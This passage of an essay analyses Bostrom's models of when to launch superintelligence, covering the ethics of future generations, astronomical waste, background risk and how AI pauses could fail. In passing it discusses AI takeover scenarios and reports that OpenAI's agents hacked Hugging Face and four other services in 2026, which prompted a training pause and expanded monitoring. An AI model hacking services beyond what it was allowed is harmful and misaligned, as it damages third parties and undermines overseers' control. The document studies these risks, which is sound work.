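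Habryka's other argument is harder to answer. He says that existing people care about the future of humanity, so an analysis that ignores that concern misrepresents their interests. He expects almost any politician to call universal infertility catastrophic, even if everyone alive could still live happily. He also points out that governments consider effects decades ahead when they set climate policy and plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries.

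Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on these things than on benefits for people alive today. They also leave large debts to later generations, so they may do those generations more harm than good. In his view, governments act more like a planner who benefits current citizens than like one who weighs all possible future people equally. Habryka agreed that people care less about the future than about themselves, but said this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out.

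The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom measures how long and how well people live but leaves out much of what they want, such as happy lives for their children and the survival of humanity. Bostrom replied that he had already argued that concern for children and concern for elderly parents roughly cancel out. He said the wish for humanity to survive belonged in a separate analysis, which he had put off and might never write.

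The answer about parents and children works only for people who are already alive. A woman of 30 who hopes to have grandchildren has no elderly relative whose interests offset that hope. A person-affecting view can count her hope if a life goes better when the person gets what she wants. Extinction would then harm her both by killing her and by denying her the grandchildren she wanted. One defender of person-affecting views made this point to Habryka, arguing that such a view could count Habryka's own concern for humanity's long-term survival as one of the interests at stake.

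The same defender rejected Habryka's comparison of the person-affecting stance to a sociopath's. The defender argued that people can sincerely believe that altruism means helping those who already exist, and that adding happy people to a world full of suffering is no substitute for helping them.

Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex ethics, and that it helps to study such parts one at a time. Several of his earlier papers did the same with the impersonal view, which he considers even further from how governments decide. Habryka did not object to that method but complained that the paper doesn't keep to it. For example, it states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy for building superintelligence.

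Habryka is right about that sentence, although the paper's subtitle and abstract both state the restriction to existing people. The surgery analogy also depends on that restriction, because a patient's children survive a failed operation, whereas a failed launch would kill them too and no later generations would be born.

### How much do people care about later generations?

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, doubts that people care strongly about the distant future. He points to falling birth rates, low savings, and emissions that keep rising despite decades of climate debate. He says most political arguments concern people who are already alive. He also objects to the impersonal view on moral grounds, because counting every possible future person makes the billions of people alive today negligible by comparison. He thinks no moral theory with that result deserves to be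 taken seriously.

Barnett's evidence shows that people make few sacrifices for distant generations, but not that they would be content for those generations never to exist. Someone who doesn't want children may still be horrified at the thought that nobody will ever have children again. Emissions also keep rising partly because no single person or country can stop them, which would be true even if most people cared a great deal about future generations.

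Barnett also cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the simplest way, did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad. That counts against Habryka's confidence about what people would say. But these participants answered without further explanation, and they might have answered differently after considering everything that extinction would prevent. The finding also doesn't show how much risk of extinction they would accept in exchange for a longer life.

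In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines asking an average person what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth the prospect of living to 1,000. He guesses that the person would be baffled by the question and would not answer 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. Some of Bostrom's readers similarly doubted that most people want radically longer lives. If most people don't, respecting their wishes weakens the case for an early launch, because they would gain less from success and might lose a future they care about.

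Häggström considers the reply that people would welcome the gamble if they thought clearly about what they really want. He calls this paternalism. He doesn't rule out all paternalism, but he rejects a kind that offers people longer lives at a 95 per cent risk of killing everyone. He wants informed consent instead. Requiring it from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

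He also calls Bostrom's premise "a kind of deniability clause", because if critics attack the conclusion as reckless, Bostrom can say he was only exploring what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks a philosopher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially if the companion paper may come too late to matter. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's priorities, but it doesn't show that the calculations are wrong. Häggström's description of the paper as "mostly in favor of rushing ahead" leaves out the pauses it recommends.

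In another post, Häggström declined to do his own calculation about a world with superintelligent AI. He said that the uncertainties were too large for a reliable result, and that a calculation used only as decoration would give an argument false prestige. The same warning applies to attempts to correct Bostrom's figures. Such corrections can show how much his launch dates depend on ignoring future generations, but they can't establish the right date.

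### What a tenth of expected life buys

One of Bostrom's readers tested this by rerunning Bostrom's first timing model on the assumption that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. The launch then moves to the latest date that reduces their life expectancy by no more than 10 per cent.

At a starting risk of 20 per cent, with safety work removing 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the best launch date for people now alive is 8.1 months away and gives them an average of 1,120 more years of life. If they accept an average of 1,008 years instead, the launch can wait about 10.9 years, and the probability of catastrophe falls to about 6 per cent.

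The table applies the reader's method to smaller and larger sacrifices, using Bostrom's assumptions.

| Share of expected life given up | Wait before launch | Expected life, rounded | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 months | 1,120 years | 18.6% |
| 1% | 3.4 years | 1,110 years | 14.0% |
| 5% | 7.3 years | 1,060 years | 9.3% |
| 10% | 10.9 years | 1,010 years | 6.4% |
| 50% | 38 years | 560 years | 0.4% |

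For every starting risk and rate of progress that Bostrom tries in this model, the reader found that a 10 per cent sacrifice postponed the launch by at least four years, and often by 10 to 20, while a 50 per cent sacrifice postponed it by at least 28. The reader concedes that the sacrifice achieves nothing if safety research makes no progress.

A long delay requires only a small sacrifice of expected life because expected life changes very slowly near its maximum. At the best launch date, the benefit of a little more safety equals the harm of a little more waiting, so moving the launch slightly has almost no effect. Waiting one year beyond that date reduces expected life by 1.7 years out of 1,120. Waiting two years reduces it by 6.4 years, and waiting four reduces it by 23. At first, doubling the extra delay roughly quadruples the loss.

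Launching earlier than the best date also reduces expected life only slightly. At a starting risk of 50 per cent, where the best wait is 9.4 years, launching five years too early reduces it by 5 per cent, and launching five years too late reduces it by 3 per cent. People who thought only of themselves would therefore have little reason to argue over the exact date.

The average sacrifice of a tenth of a long life would be shared unequally. In the model, 24 per cent of people die before the later launch and lose the whole of that life, compared with about 2 per cent who die before the earlier one. The delay raises humanity's chance of surviving the launch from 81 to 94 per cent, but lowers each person's chance of reaching the long life from 80 to 71 per cent. In reality, most of those who die waiting would be old, so a young person could support the delay and give up little, while an 85-year-old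 might give up nearly all of their chance at a long life.

Bostrom's constant mortality hazard also overstates the sacrifice. It implies that 24 per cent of people alive today would die within 10.9 years, but projected death counts put the figure at about 9 per cent. With the lower figure, the chance of reaching the long life would be about 85 per cent with the longer pause and 81 per cent with the shorter one. The longer pause would then be better on average even for people alive today, so they would not be making a sacrifice.

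### Mixed and uncertain views

Choosing a sacrifice of 10 per cent leaves open how much someone has to care about future generations to make it. One way to find out is to give the planner a second goal. Let *L*(*t*) be the expected life of a person alive today if the launch comes after *t* years, and *P*(*t*) the catastrophe probability at that date. If *V* is the value of later generations, in years of life per person now alive, the planner chooses *t* to maximise

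*L*(*t*) + *V* × (1 − *P*(*t*))

When *V* is zero, this is Bostrom's model. When it is 1,400, the planner values later generations as much as the full 1,400-year lives of everyone alive today. That is about 11 trillion years of life, or 140 billion lives of 80 years each. At the current birth rate, that many people would be born in roughly a thousand years. The results below use the same pace of research and starting risk of 20 per cent.

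| Value of later generations, compared with the long lives of everyone now alive | Best wait | Risk at launch | Expected life given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.1 months | 18.6% | None |
| One-tenth | 1.4 years | 17.2% | 0.1% |
| Half | 4.2 years | 12.9% | 1.6% |
| The same | 7.1 years | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| Ten times | 28 years | 1.1% | 36% |

A wait of 10.9 years is best for someone who values later generations about 1.8 times as much as the long lives of everyone now alive. That is a strong concern for the future, so the reader's example doesn't show that a slight departure from Bostrom's premise leads to an 11-year pause. A slight departure, in which later generations count for a tenth as much, roughly doubles the wait to 1.4 years. But anyone who expects humanity to last another thousand years at its present size, and counts those lives equally, has a reason to wait about seven years.

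Many people are unsure which moral view is right, and they could multiply the value each view places on later generations by how likely they think the view is to be correct. Someone who is 90 per cent confident that only people now alive count, and gives a 10 per cent chance to a view on which later generations matter ten times as much, would then wait 7.1 years. If the second view valued them a thousand times as much, the same 10 per cent would lead to a wait of more than 50 years. Under this method, a view that people consider improbable can determine the decision if it places enough value on later generations.

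Bostrom described the person-affecting view as possibly one caucus in a "moral parliament", an approach that limits this effect. Each moral view gets delegates in proportion to how plausible it seems, and the delegates bargain. Delegates for future generations couldn't impose a 50-year wait with a tenth of the seats. But they could probably get a few years, because waiting 3.4 years instead of 8 months shortens the expected life of people now alive by only 1 per cent. They might offer support for research on ageing in return.

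Even a planner who cared only about humanity's survival would eventually launch if waiting had dangers of its own. Suppose that wars, pandemics and other disasters carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction each year, and that a successful launch would remove that risk. In the same example, this planner would launch after about 29 years. By then the launch risk would be just under 1 per cent, and another year of research would reduce it by less than the 0.1 percentage points of risk added by waiting that year.

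## What does delay cost in cosmic resources?

Even in a world without wars or pandemics, waiting would leave starlight unused while the expansion of space carried galaxies out of reach. On the impersonal view, these resources matter because of the people they could have supported.

### Potential lives per second

Bostrom put numbers on this loss in his 2003 paper. He counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, because other civilisations might reach more distant regions first. It contains roughly 10¹³ stars. He assumed that a future civilisation could run human minds on computers, that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ at most. The supercluster could then support

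10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

people at once. If each of them lived for a century, a century's delay would cost 10³⁸ lives, or in round numbers 10²⁹ for every second.

He also made an estimate for people with ordinary human bodies, for readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person. With ten billion people around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. On this lower count, a year's delay would prevent about 16 trillion lives for every person who dies in 2026.

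Bostrom thinks that people who aren't utilitarians should also regard this as a loss. Someone who values friendship, good character or beauty more than happiness can reach the same conclusion. They only have to accept that a person's welfare doesn't matter less because many other people exist or because that person lives later.

### Why safety still comes first

These numbers look like an overwhelming argument for speed. But extinction would cost the same potential lives, and it would cost all of them. Suppose that the resources would last for *T* years and that people would use them at a steady rate. A delay of *d* years then loses a share *d*/*T* of the future. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point adds 1 per cent of the future to what people can expect. The two are equal when

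*d* = 0.01 × *T*

Bostrom doesn't set out this calculation, but he says that galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is one billion years, a percentage point of safety is worth a delay of 10 million years, and if *T* is ten billion, it is worth 100 million. The number of lives cancels out because it multiplies both sides, so the result is the same whether each second of delay loses 10¹³ lives or 10²⁹.

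The tolerable delay is longer still if humanity's prospects are poor. If humanity had only a 50 per cent chance of reaching the stars, there would be a 50 per cent chance that starting late would lose nothing, so raising the chance of success by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 20 million years.

By this calculation, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it reduces existential risk by at least a millionth of a percentage point. Under the break-even rule for people alive today, the same pause would have to reduce the risk by 7.7 percentage points.

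The argument depends heavily on treating future lives as equal to present ones. Bostrom says that some discounting of the future would leave his conclusion intact, but this is true only if the rate is very low. If the value of lives fell by 3 per cent for each year they lay in the future, delaying everything by a year would reduce the value of the whole future by 3 per cent. A percentage point of safety would then justify a delay of about four months. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, it would justify a delay of a century. Most utilitarians reject such discounting, but people who accept it at the rates economists commonly use can again justify pauses of only a few years.

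### How fast the reachable universe shrinks

The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out how much a delay would cost in galaxies. Light that leaves Earth today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. It will never reach anything further off, because the space in between is expanding too quickly. The sphere within reach holds about 20 billion galaxies, and its radius shrinks by about one light year every year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the share lost each year is three times the share by which the radius shrinks:

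3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion

Ord estimates the loss at about one part in five billion, or three galaxies, a year. Figures in a cosmology paper, *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013), imply almost the same radius, 16.7 billion light years.

| Years of delay | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 99.98% |
| 10 million | 99.8% |
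| 100 million | 98% |
| 1 billion | 80% |
| 10 billion | 20% |

Slower spacecraft would reach fewer galaxies, but a delay would reduce that number by about the same percentage. By these figures, a one-percentage-point gain in safety is worth a delay of 50 million years, five times Bostrom's lower bound.

Each year of delay loses three galaxies, but Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rejects a "grand strategy of haste" because what matters is the share of humanity's potential that disappears. In the later paper, he adds that a year's delay would make up for this loss if it made spacecraft faster by one part in five billion, or improved what people did in each galaxy by the same fraction.

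Unused starlight matters even less. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as light. A civilisation that learned to collect this energy would lose little from the starlight that had escaped before it arrived.

It might also prefer to save its energy for later. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years, the same energy could in principle support a trillion times as much computation as it could today. He warns that there may be no hardware that works at such temperatures, and notes that other researchers dispute the strategy. But if the strategy worked, most of the simulated lives that Bostrom counted as lost each second could still be lived later, using the same matter.

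All these figures are based on the assumption that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. If it grew stronger, space might eventually tear galaxies apart, and civilisations would have less time. If it weakened enough, they could reach an unlimited number of galaxies. Ord says that the best estimates are consistent with a constant density but do not yet rule out the alternatives.

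### What people now alive could gain from space

At the end of the 2003 paper, Bostrom considers utilitarians who care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. If none of those people will live long enough to use the resources of space, extinction would take about 40 years from each of them. He places that loss in "the same big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would then be very important but would not automatically take priority, and each utilitarian should work on whichever problem they could do the most good on.

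But he doubts that anyone can be so sure. Technology forecasts have a poor record, so he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of a life-extension breakthrough within our lifetimes below 1 per cent.

How much that chance is worth depends on what one person could do with enormous resources. Bill Gates doesn't seem vastly better off than many people with far less money, which suggests that, with today's technology, wealth soon stops adding much to wellbeing. But advanced technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers, and Bostrom sees no clear point at which more of these would stop being valuable. If there is no such point, even a 1 per cent chance of living for billions of years could be worth more to people alive today than anything else they might gain.

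That prospect makes both safety and speed matter more to them, which is why Bostrom thinks they must balance the two.

For people alive today, the loss of reachable cosmic resources adds almost nothing to the case for speed. In a year, about 0.77 per cent of them die and lose everything they might have gained, while one five-billionth of the reachable resources disappears. The loss from deaths is nearly 40 million times larger.

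### Other disasters set a nearer limit

On the impersonal view, the main reason to end a pause has to be that a successful launch would remove other existential risks. A simple model gives the rule behind the 29-year wait of the planner who cared only about humanity's survival. Each year that humanity waits, something other than AI destroys it with probability *s*, while safety research reduces the probability of catastrophe *p* at a continuous rate *r*.

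Waiting a little longer reduces the launch risk at the rate *r* × *p*. It also lowers the chance of success at the rate *s* × (1 − *p*), because a disaster during the wait makes a difference only if the launch would have gone well. The planner should stop waiting when these are equal, which happens when

*p* = *s* / (*s* + *r*)

This is the stopping risk on the impersonal view. The table uses a starting risk of 20 per cent. The loss of galaxies fits the same formula, because it also removes a fixed share of the future each year.

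| Share of the future lost per year of waiting | Best wait if research removes 10% of the remaining risk a year | Risk at launch | Best wait if it removes 1% a year | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 years | 9% | None | 20% |
| 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% | 79 years | 9% |
| 0.01% | 51 years | 0.09% | 300 years | 1% |
| 1 part in 5 billion (galaxies only) | 175 years | 2 in a billion | 1,600 years | 2 in 100 million |

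When research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, each tenfold fall in the yearly loss adds only about 22 years to the wait. The wait in the last row is therefore 175 years, even though one percentage point of safety is worth 50 million years of delay. By then, almost no risk remains for research to remove.

The most important number is therefore *s*, and nobody knows it well. Supporters of a late slowdown put the risk of a war, pandemic or other major shock at around 1 per cent a year, but *s* should be lower because humanity would recover from most such shocks. If one in ten shocks ended humanity's long-term prospects, *s* would be 0.1 per cent and the planner would wait 29 years instead of eight.

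Even that may be too high, because the only relevant part of *s* is the danger that a successful launch would remove. A superintelligence might prevent pandemics but leave rival states able to fight each other with far better weapons. Such wars would threaten humanity no matter when the launch happened, so they would give the planner little reason to hurry.

There is some old evidence that the other risks are large enough to matter. *Differential technological development* describes a simple model based on a survey of attendees at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. In that model, faster progress towards advanced AI could easily reduce total exposure to the most extreme risks, because the world would spend less time facing the other risks without AI's help. However, the survey's estimates predate modern AI systems.

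Some economists have a more general objection to slowing down. If the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is, slower progress keeps humanity at each dangerous stage for longer. For example, if a stage carries a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, the total risk is about 5 per cent over 50 years and 9.5 per cent over 100.

This objection applies less directly to a pause in AI, because much of the danger comes from the launch itself and research can reduce that danger beforehand. But biotechnology and weapons would keep developing during the pause. If they raised *s* from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the stopping risk would rise from 0.9 to 9 per cent, and a planner who had expected to wait for decades might have to launch at once.

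A government may also face more danger than humanity does. If it fears a nuclear attack, it might put the yearly risk to itself at 1 per cent, even if the yearly risk of human extinction is only 0.1 per cent. With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, it would launch AI once the risk of doing so fell to 9 per cent, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until it fell to 0.9 per cent.

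Publishing safety research could then backfire. Suppose this government's own researchers cannot get the risk below 12 per cent. If a more careful developer published a technique that cut the risk to 7 per cent, the government would launch immediately. Without the technique, it might have waited until the careful developer had built something much safer.

### When safety research slows down

A wait of 175 years assumes that researchers keep removing a tenth of the remaining risk every year, until a one-in-five chance of catastrophe has fallen to two in a billion. Such steady progress is very unlikely. Researchers would probably solve the easier problems first, and after a few decades they might have little left to learn without building more capable systems. Over 175 years, a society could also lose interest, stop funding the work or forget some of what it had learned. No one could confirm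 a risk of two in a billion either, because the chance that the researchers had misunderstood the problem would be far larger.

If progress stopped completely after 40 years, the risk would be about 0.3 per cent. A planner worried only about receding galaxies should launch then, because further delay would put slightly more galaxies out of reach without reducing the risk.

If progress slowed without ever stopping, the same planner would wait much longer than 175 years. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and research cuts it to half that level after ten years, a third after 20, a quarter after 30, and so on. The table shows how the best wait changes.

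| Share of the future lost per year of waiting | Best wait with steady progress of 10% a year | Best wait if progress keeps slowing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 years | 5 years |
| 0.1% | 29 years | 36 years |
| 1 part in 5 billion (galaxies only) | 175 years | 100,000 years |

The waits in the first two rows change by only a few years, while the wait in the last row changes several hundredfold. Receding galaxies therefore can't provide a usable limit for a pause, because that limit would depend almost entirely on how research goes in the distant future.

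With a starting risk of 20 per cent, launching AI today would succeed 80 per cent of the time. Even a pause that was certain to make AI perfectly safe would therefore not be worthwhile if humanity's chance of surviving the pause was below 80 per cent. Whatever the pace of research, this limits a pause to 22 years if the background risk is 1 per cent a year, and to 223 years if it is 0.1 per cent. If the only loss from delay were galaxies receding out of reach, the limit would be over a billion years.

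### A danger that never ends

When Bostrom compares safety with speed, he assumes that people who avoid extinction can look forward to billions of years. If they are likely to die out soon afterwards, they gain much less by surviving a launch. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this point to argue that reducing existential risk is important but not overwhelmingly so. Harris explains in *Summary* that, on Thorstad's analysis, making a catastrophe less likely is worth more in a world that is already fairly safe.

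If humanity faced a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction every year after a launch, it could expect to survive for about another thousand years. Reducing the launch risk by one percentage point would then preserve an average of ten years of civilisation. If civilisation could expect to last a billion years, the same reduction would preserve an average of ten million years.

Restoring the larger figure requires arguing that the present danger is temporary. Space settlement is one reason to think so. Ord expects a civilisation spread over many stars and galaxies to be much harder to destroy, because a disaster in one place need not reach the others. A well-behaved superintelligence might also end the danger by itself. But then much of the value of making the launch safer depends on a further prediction about what would happen after a successful launch.

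### If AI settles the galaxies instead

Astronomical waste is an argument for caution only if a failed AI launch would leave the galaxies empty, and some people who favour faster AI development doubt that it would. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life on Earth would leave nobody to use the stars, but an AI capable of killing everyone could probably also build spacecraft. It might settle the galaxies itself and create minds there whose lives are worth living. A utilitarian who gives no special weight to the human species would then have to ask how much value had been lost.

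These critics agree that the deaths of everyone alive would be terrible. They also accept that a utilitarian could defend a delay by showing that AI successors would lack consciousness, suffer greatly or pursue worse goals. But they object that people who appeal to astronomical waste rarely provide evidence for any of these claims, and so seem to rely on an unstated preference for humans. They compare the arrival of AI successors to each human generation dying and leaving the world to the next.

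Consciousness is the most obvious difference, since people know that humans have it. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, whatever it is made of, so they think an AI could be conscious. But the AI that took over might not be, and it might not create other conscious minds. Nate Soares thinks the most likely result of a takeover is a universe with little or no conscious experience, in which the AI has turned matter into vast numbers of some pointless object. A utilitarian would count that as almost the same as leaving the galaxies empty.

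Other opponents argue that an AI might have entirely different values from ours, whereas children usually care about many of the same things as their parents because they share genes and a culture. The critics reply that an AI's goals won't be random, because it learns from human writing and people choose how to train it. But a misaligned AI is one whose training has failed in some important way. If it has also killed eight billion people, there is little reason to expect it to promote the wellbeing of whoever comes next.

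To test how much people care about the species, one critic imagines two futures. In the first, everyone alive lives another hundred years in a utopia and dies painlessly, and then conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the second, everyone alive has two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. He expects most people to prefer the first, even though it ends the human species. They probably would, but the two futures also differ greatly in how they treat people alive today. A fairer test would give the present generation the same life in both futures and change only who comes afterwards.

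Some opponents deny that potential AI minds have any claim to exist. They say that not creating them would harm nobody, while people alive now want humanity to continue. But in saying so they abandon the impersonal view, on which the argument from astronomical waste depends. Their objection also doesn't settle which successors would be better if somebody will inhabit the future either way.

The critics think the uncertainty is symmetrical, since AI successors might create less value than humans or more, and so see no reason to make delay the default. But on the impersonal view, taking time to investigate would lose little. A century spent studying machine consciousness would lose one part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies. Other existential risks would add a much larger loss over a century, but at 0.1 per cent a year, a five-year delay would lose only about 0.5 per cent of the future.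 People who survive could also hand the future to AI later if they decided that was best, whereas extinction would be irreversible. The critics fear that a delay might entrench human control permanently.

The model of background risk can include the value of AI successors. Let *v* be the value of a future settled by a misaligned AI, as a share of the value of one that humans settle. A failed launch then loses only 1 − *v* of the future, so the planner stops waiting when

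(1 − *v*) × *p* = *s* / (*s* + *r*)

The results below use a starting risk of 20 per cent, safety progress of 10 per cent a year and a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year. They assume that a background disaster would leave no successors of any kind.

| Value of a future settled by misaligned AI | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| As bad as the human future would be good | 36 years | 0.5% |
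| Nothing | 29 years | 0.9% |
| Half as good | 22 years | 1.9% |
| Nine-tenths as good | 7 years | 9.4% |
| Equally good | None | 20% |

The wait shortens to a few years only if AI successors are nearly as valuable as humans. If they are equally valuable, safety work no longer affects whether someone makes good use of the galaxies, so only speed matters. In that case, a strict utilitarian should launch at once, even if the launch were certain to kill everyone, because by Bostrom's lower estimate a one-second delay would forgo more than a thousand times as many lives as there are people on Earth.

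The critics instead recommend suspending judgement about the distant future and weighing the risks and benefits for people alive today. That brings back the break-even rule of about 0.77 percentage points a year. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify leaving the distant future out of the calculation. Someone who thought AI successors were equally likely to be worth nothing or as much as humans would set *v* at one half and wait 22 years.

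## Can a pause be kept short in practice?

In the models, a planner picks a launch date and everyone waits for it. In reality, several companies could each launch a system without asking the others, and a government can stop only the developers it has power over. Nobody who starts a pause can promise when it will end. Bostrom warns that some ways of aiming for the best date could make the timing much worse.

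### Who decides when the waiting ends

Suppose five developers all care about safety but estimate the best launch date differently, so they would wait one, two, three, four and five years. If each is free to launch, the wait lasts one year, because the least patient developer decides for everyone. If they have signed an agreement that ends only when all five consent, it lasts five years, because the most patient one decides.

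The average estimate is three years in both cases. A pause can therefore be much too short or much too long even if the estimates are right on average. Competition tends to make it too short, and an agreement that any member can prolong tends to make it too long.

### Four ways a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Most of the ones about timing fall into four groups.

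If a pause comes before anything dangerous exists, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help. Unheeded warnings can do similar damage if no catastrophe follows. This weakens the case for pausing early as a precaution. If missing the late pause raises the launch risk from 15 to 30 per cent, an early pause that made people 10 percentage points less likely to accept the late one would add 1.5 percentage points to the expected risk. That is about twice the yearly cost of delay under the break-even rule.

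AI work can also move elsewhere during a pause. Developers might continue in secret or in less cooperative states, and those who carry on may be the least careful. If a government exempts national security, work may shift to the military, where there is less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Countries that sign a treaty may cheat, or accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict. If work continues in these ways, the pause might not delay AI by much, and few people would die waiting for it, but AI could be launched by people who take fewer precautions.

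A third danger is a jump in AI's abilities when the pause ends. A ban on training new systems doesn't stop engineers from making faster chips or better algorithms. Suppose these improvements double the effective computing power that developers can get for the same budget every year. The first new system could then use twice as much as the last one after a one-year pause, and 32 times as much after a five-year pause. People would not have had the chance to learn from the weaker systems in between. Bostrom imagines an extreme case in which the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on ordinary consumer hardware and nobody could control it.

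A pause can also become permanent without anyone deciding to give up superintelligence for good. Politicians might present it as a short break and then keep extending it.

For people alive today, Bostrom's figures imply a limit on how much risk of a permanent pause is worth accepting. If a 1.3-year pause would cut the launch risk from 30 to 15 per cent, launching without it gives each person an average of 980 more years, and launching after it gives about 1,180, allowing for deaths during the wait. A permanent ban gives them 40 years. The pause is therefore worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 17.5 per cent. If it would only cut the launch risk from 10 to 5 per cent, that limit falls to about 4.5 per cent.

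Preventing one of these failures can make another more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban both the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and research into better algorithms. That would make a jump smaller, but it would require much more control over researchers and companies. Bostrom fears that a strong system of control could push the world towards totalitarianism.

One critic called most of the list straw men. He said the warning about pausing too early might have applied in 2023 but was unlikely to apply in 2026. He is probably right about that. Now that AI agents have broken into real companies, few people would think a pause had nothing to address.

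His complaint is less convincing for the rest of the list. Rivals have an obvious motive to keep working, and chips will improve under any law that doesn't restrict them, so both problems could arise even if the pause were well designed. But Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of the failures are. A long list of possible harms can't show that pausing is worse than carrying on, because someone could write an equally long list for carrying on. He also mentions that a failed campaign could have a benefit, since governments might fund more safety research as a milder alternative.

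Bostrom's list also includes an economic recession. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a pause would cause one. If developers stopped building more powerful systems tomorrow, people could still use the existing ones, and businesses could keep finding new uses for them.

### How a short pause could become endless

Bostrom describes two ways in which people could keep extending a pause even though they never wanted it to be permanent.

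One is the swimmer at the edge of cold water who has decided to swim but keeps putting off the unpleasant moment. Bostrom estimates that a constant discount rate would have to be around 50 per cent a minute to explain this. Nobody discounts the rest of their life so steeply. People instead give special weight to whatever is about to happen, which psychologists and economists call hyperbolic discounting.

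Giving extra weight to the present could delay a launch forever. Suppose that launching causes 10 units of fear and danger on the day and brings 15 units of benefit later, and that the people in charge give everything after today half weight. Launching today is then worth 7.5 − 10, or −2.5, so they refuse. Launching next year is worth half of (15 − 10), or +2.5, so they sincerely plan to do it. A year later, the calculation is the same and they postpone it again. Someone who discounted at a steady 3 per cent a year would launch the first time.

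Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an official who says "not yet" is putting off a frightening decision or has seen a bad test result.

The other mechanism can operate even if everyone is consistent. The people who control the launch might always be young and healthy enough to prefer to wait decades. After those decades, other young and healthy people would have replaced them and would have their own reasons to wait.

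Under the break-even rule, if research removes 2 per cent of the remaining risk each year, a planner acting for the whole population, 0.77 per cent of whom die each year, should launch when the risk falls to about 28 per cent. A committee whose members have only a 0.2 per cent chance of dying each year should wait until it falls to about 9 per cent, which takes another 55 years. A committee that keeps replacing its members does not become less patient over time, the way a single member would as she aged.

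The committee eventually launches, because research keeps reducing the risk. This mechanism alone therefore produces a very long pause, while the swimmer's hesitation could last forever. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent both. He worries more about a world in which one developer dominates or an international body has wide discretion over the launch date.

### Three kinds of pause

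How long a pause lasts depends largely on who imposes it. Bostrom compares three cases.

| Who pauses | Likely length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A leading developer, using up its lead | A few months at most | A rival catches up |
| A government, by a national moratorium | Longer, with a risk of lasting too long | The government lifts it |
| Many states, by an international ban | Possibly permanent | The members agree to lift it, or the agreement breaks down |

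He finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new law or enforcement system and can hardly become permanent. If the danger is very clear, the rival that catches up might also agree to stop, which would extend the pause for a while.

The drawback is that only a developer with a lead can pause and stay ahead. In *AI #195*, a November 2026 issue of a weekly AI newsletter, Zvi reports that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of AI capabilities and was three points behind on another. If the two companies are that close, neither could pause for long without falling behind.

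A government can hold back all the companies in its own country, so its moratorium can last longer. Bostrom thinks how easily it ends depends on why it was imposed. If officials impose it as a practical measure, they can lift it when circumstances change. Lifting it would be much harder if it resulted from a mass movement that had made the idea of superintelligence shameful. Rodriguez reports that two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. An American moratorium might therefore come from a mass movement, which Bostrom considers more likely to make it permanent.

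Unlike a company's pause, a strictly enforced international ban stops AI development everywhere, so no rival can catch up and force a decision. If states enforce the ban loosely, development continues in the least cooperative states or in secret programmes. The enforcement system could also outlive its purpose. Like Bostrom, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, fears concentrated power. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he calls the capture and centralised control of AI the biggest danger, and he thinks others exaggerate the risk of an AI takeover.

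Bostrom suggests a more limited agreement for a close race between the United States and China. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors might check that their biggest AI centres were idle. This would give researchers some time that neither country could safely take alone, without committing either to a permanent ban.

### The pauses of 2026

Until 2026, arguments about how pauses end were mostly theoretical. That summer, two leading companies interrupted some of their own training.

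On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for doing well at tasks. One trigger was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The other was early evidence that Astra, then in development, might be capable of the most serious kind of hacking described in OpenAI's safety rules.

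OpenAI used the two weeks to isolate its research systems better and expand its monitoring. It now expects staff to stop any activity that triggers the most serious kind of alert, unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

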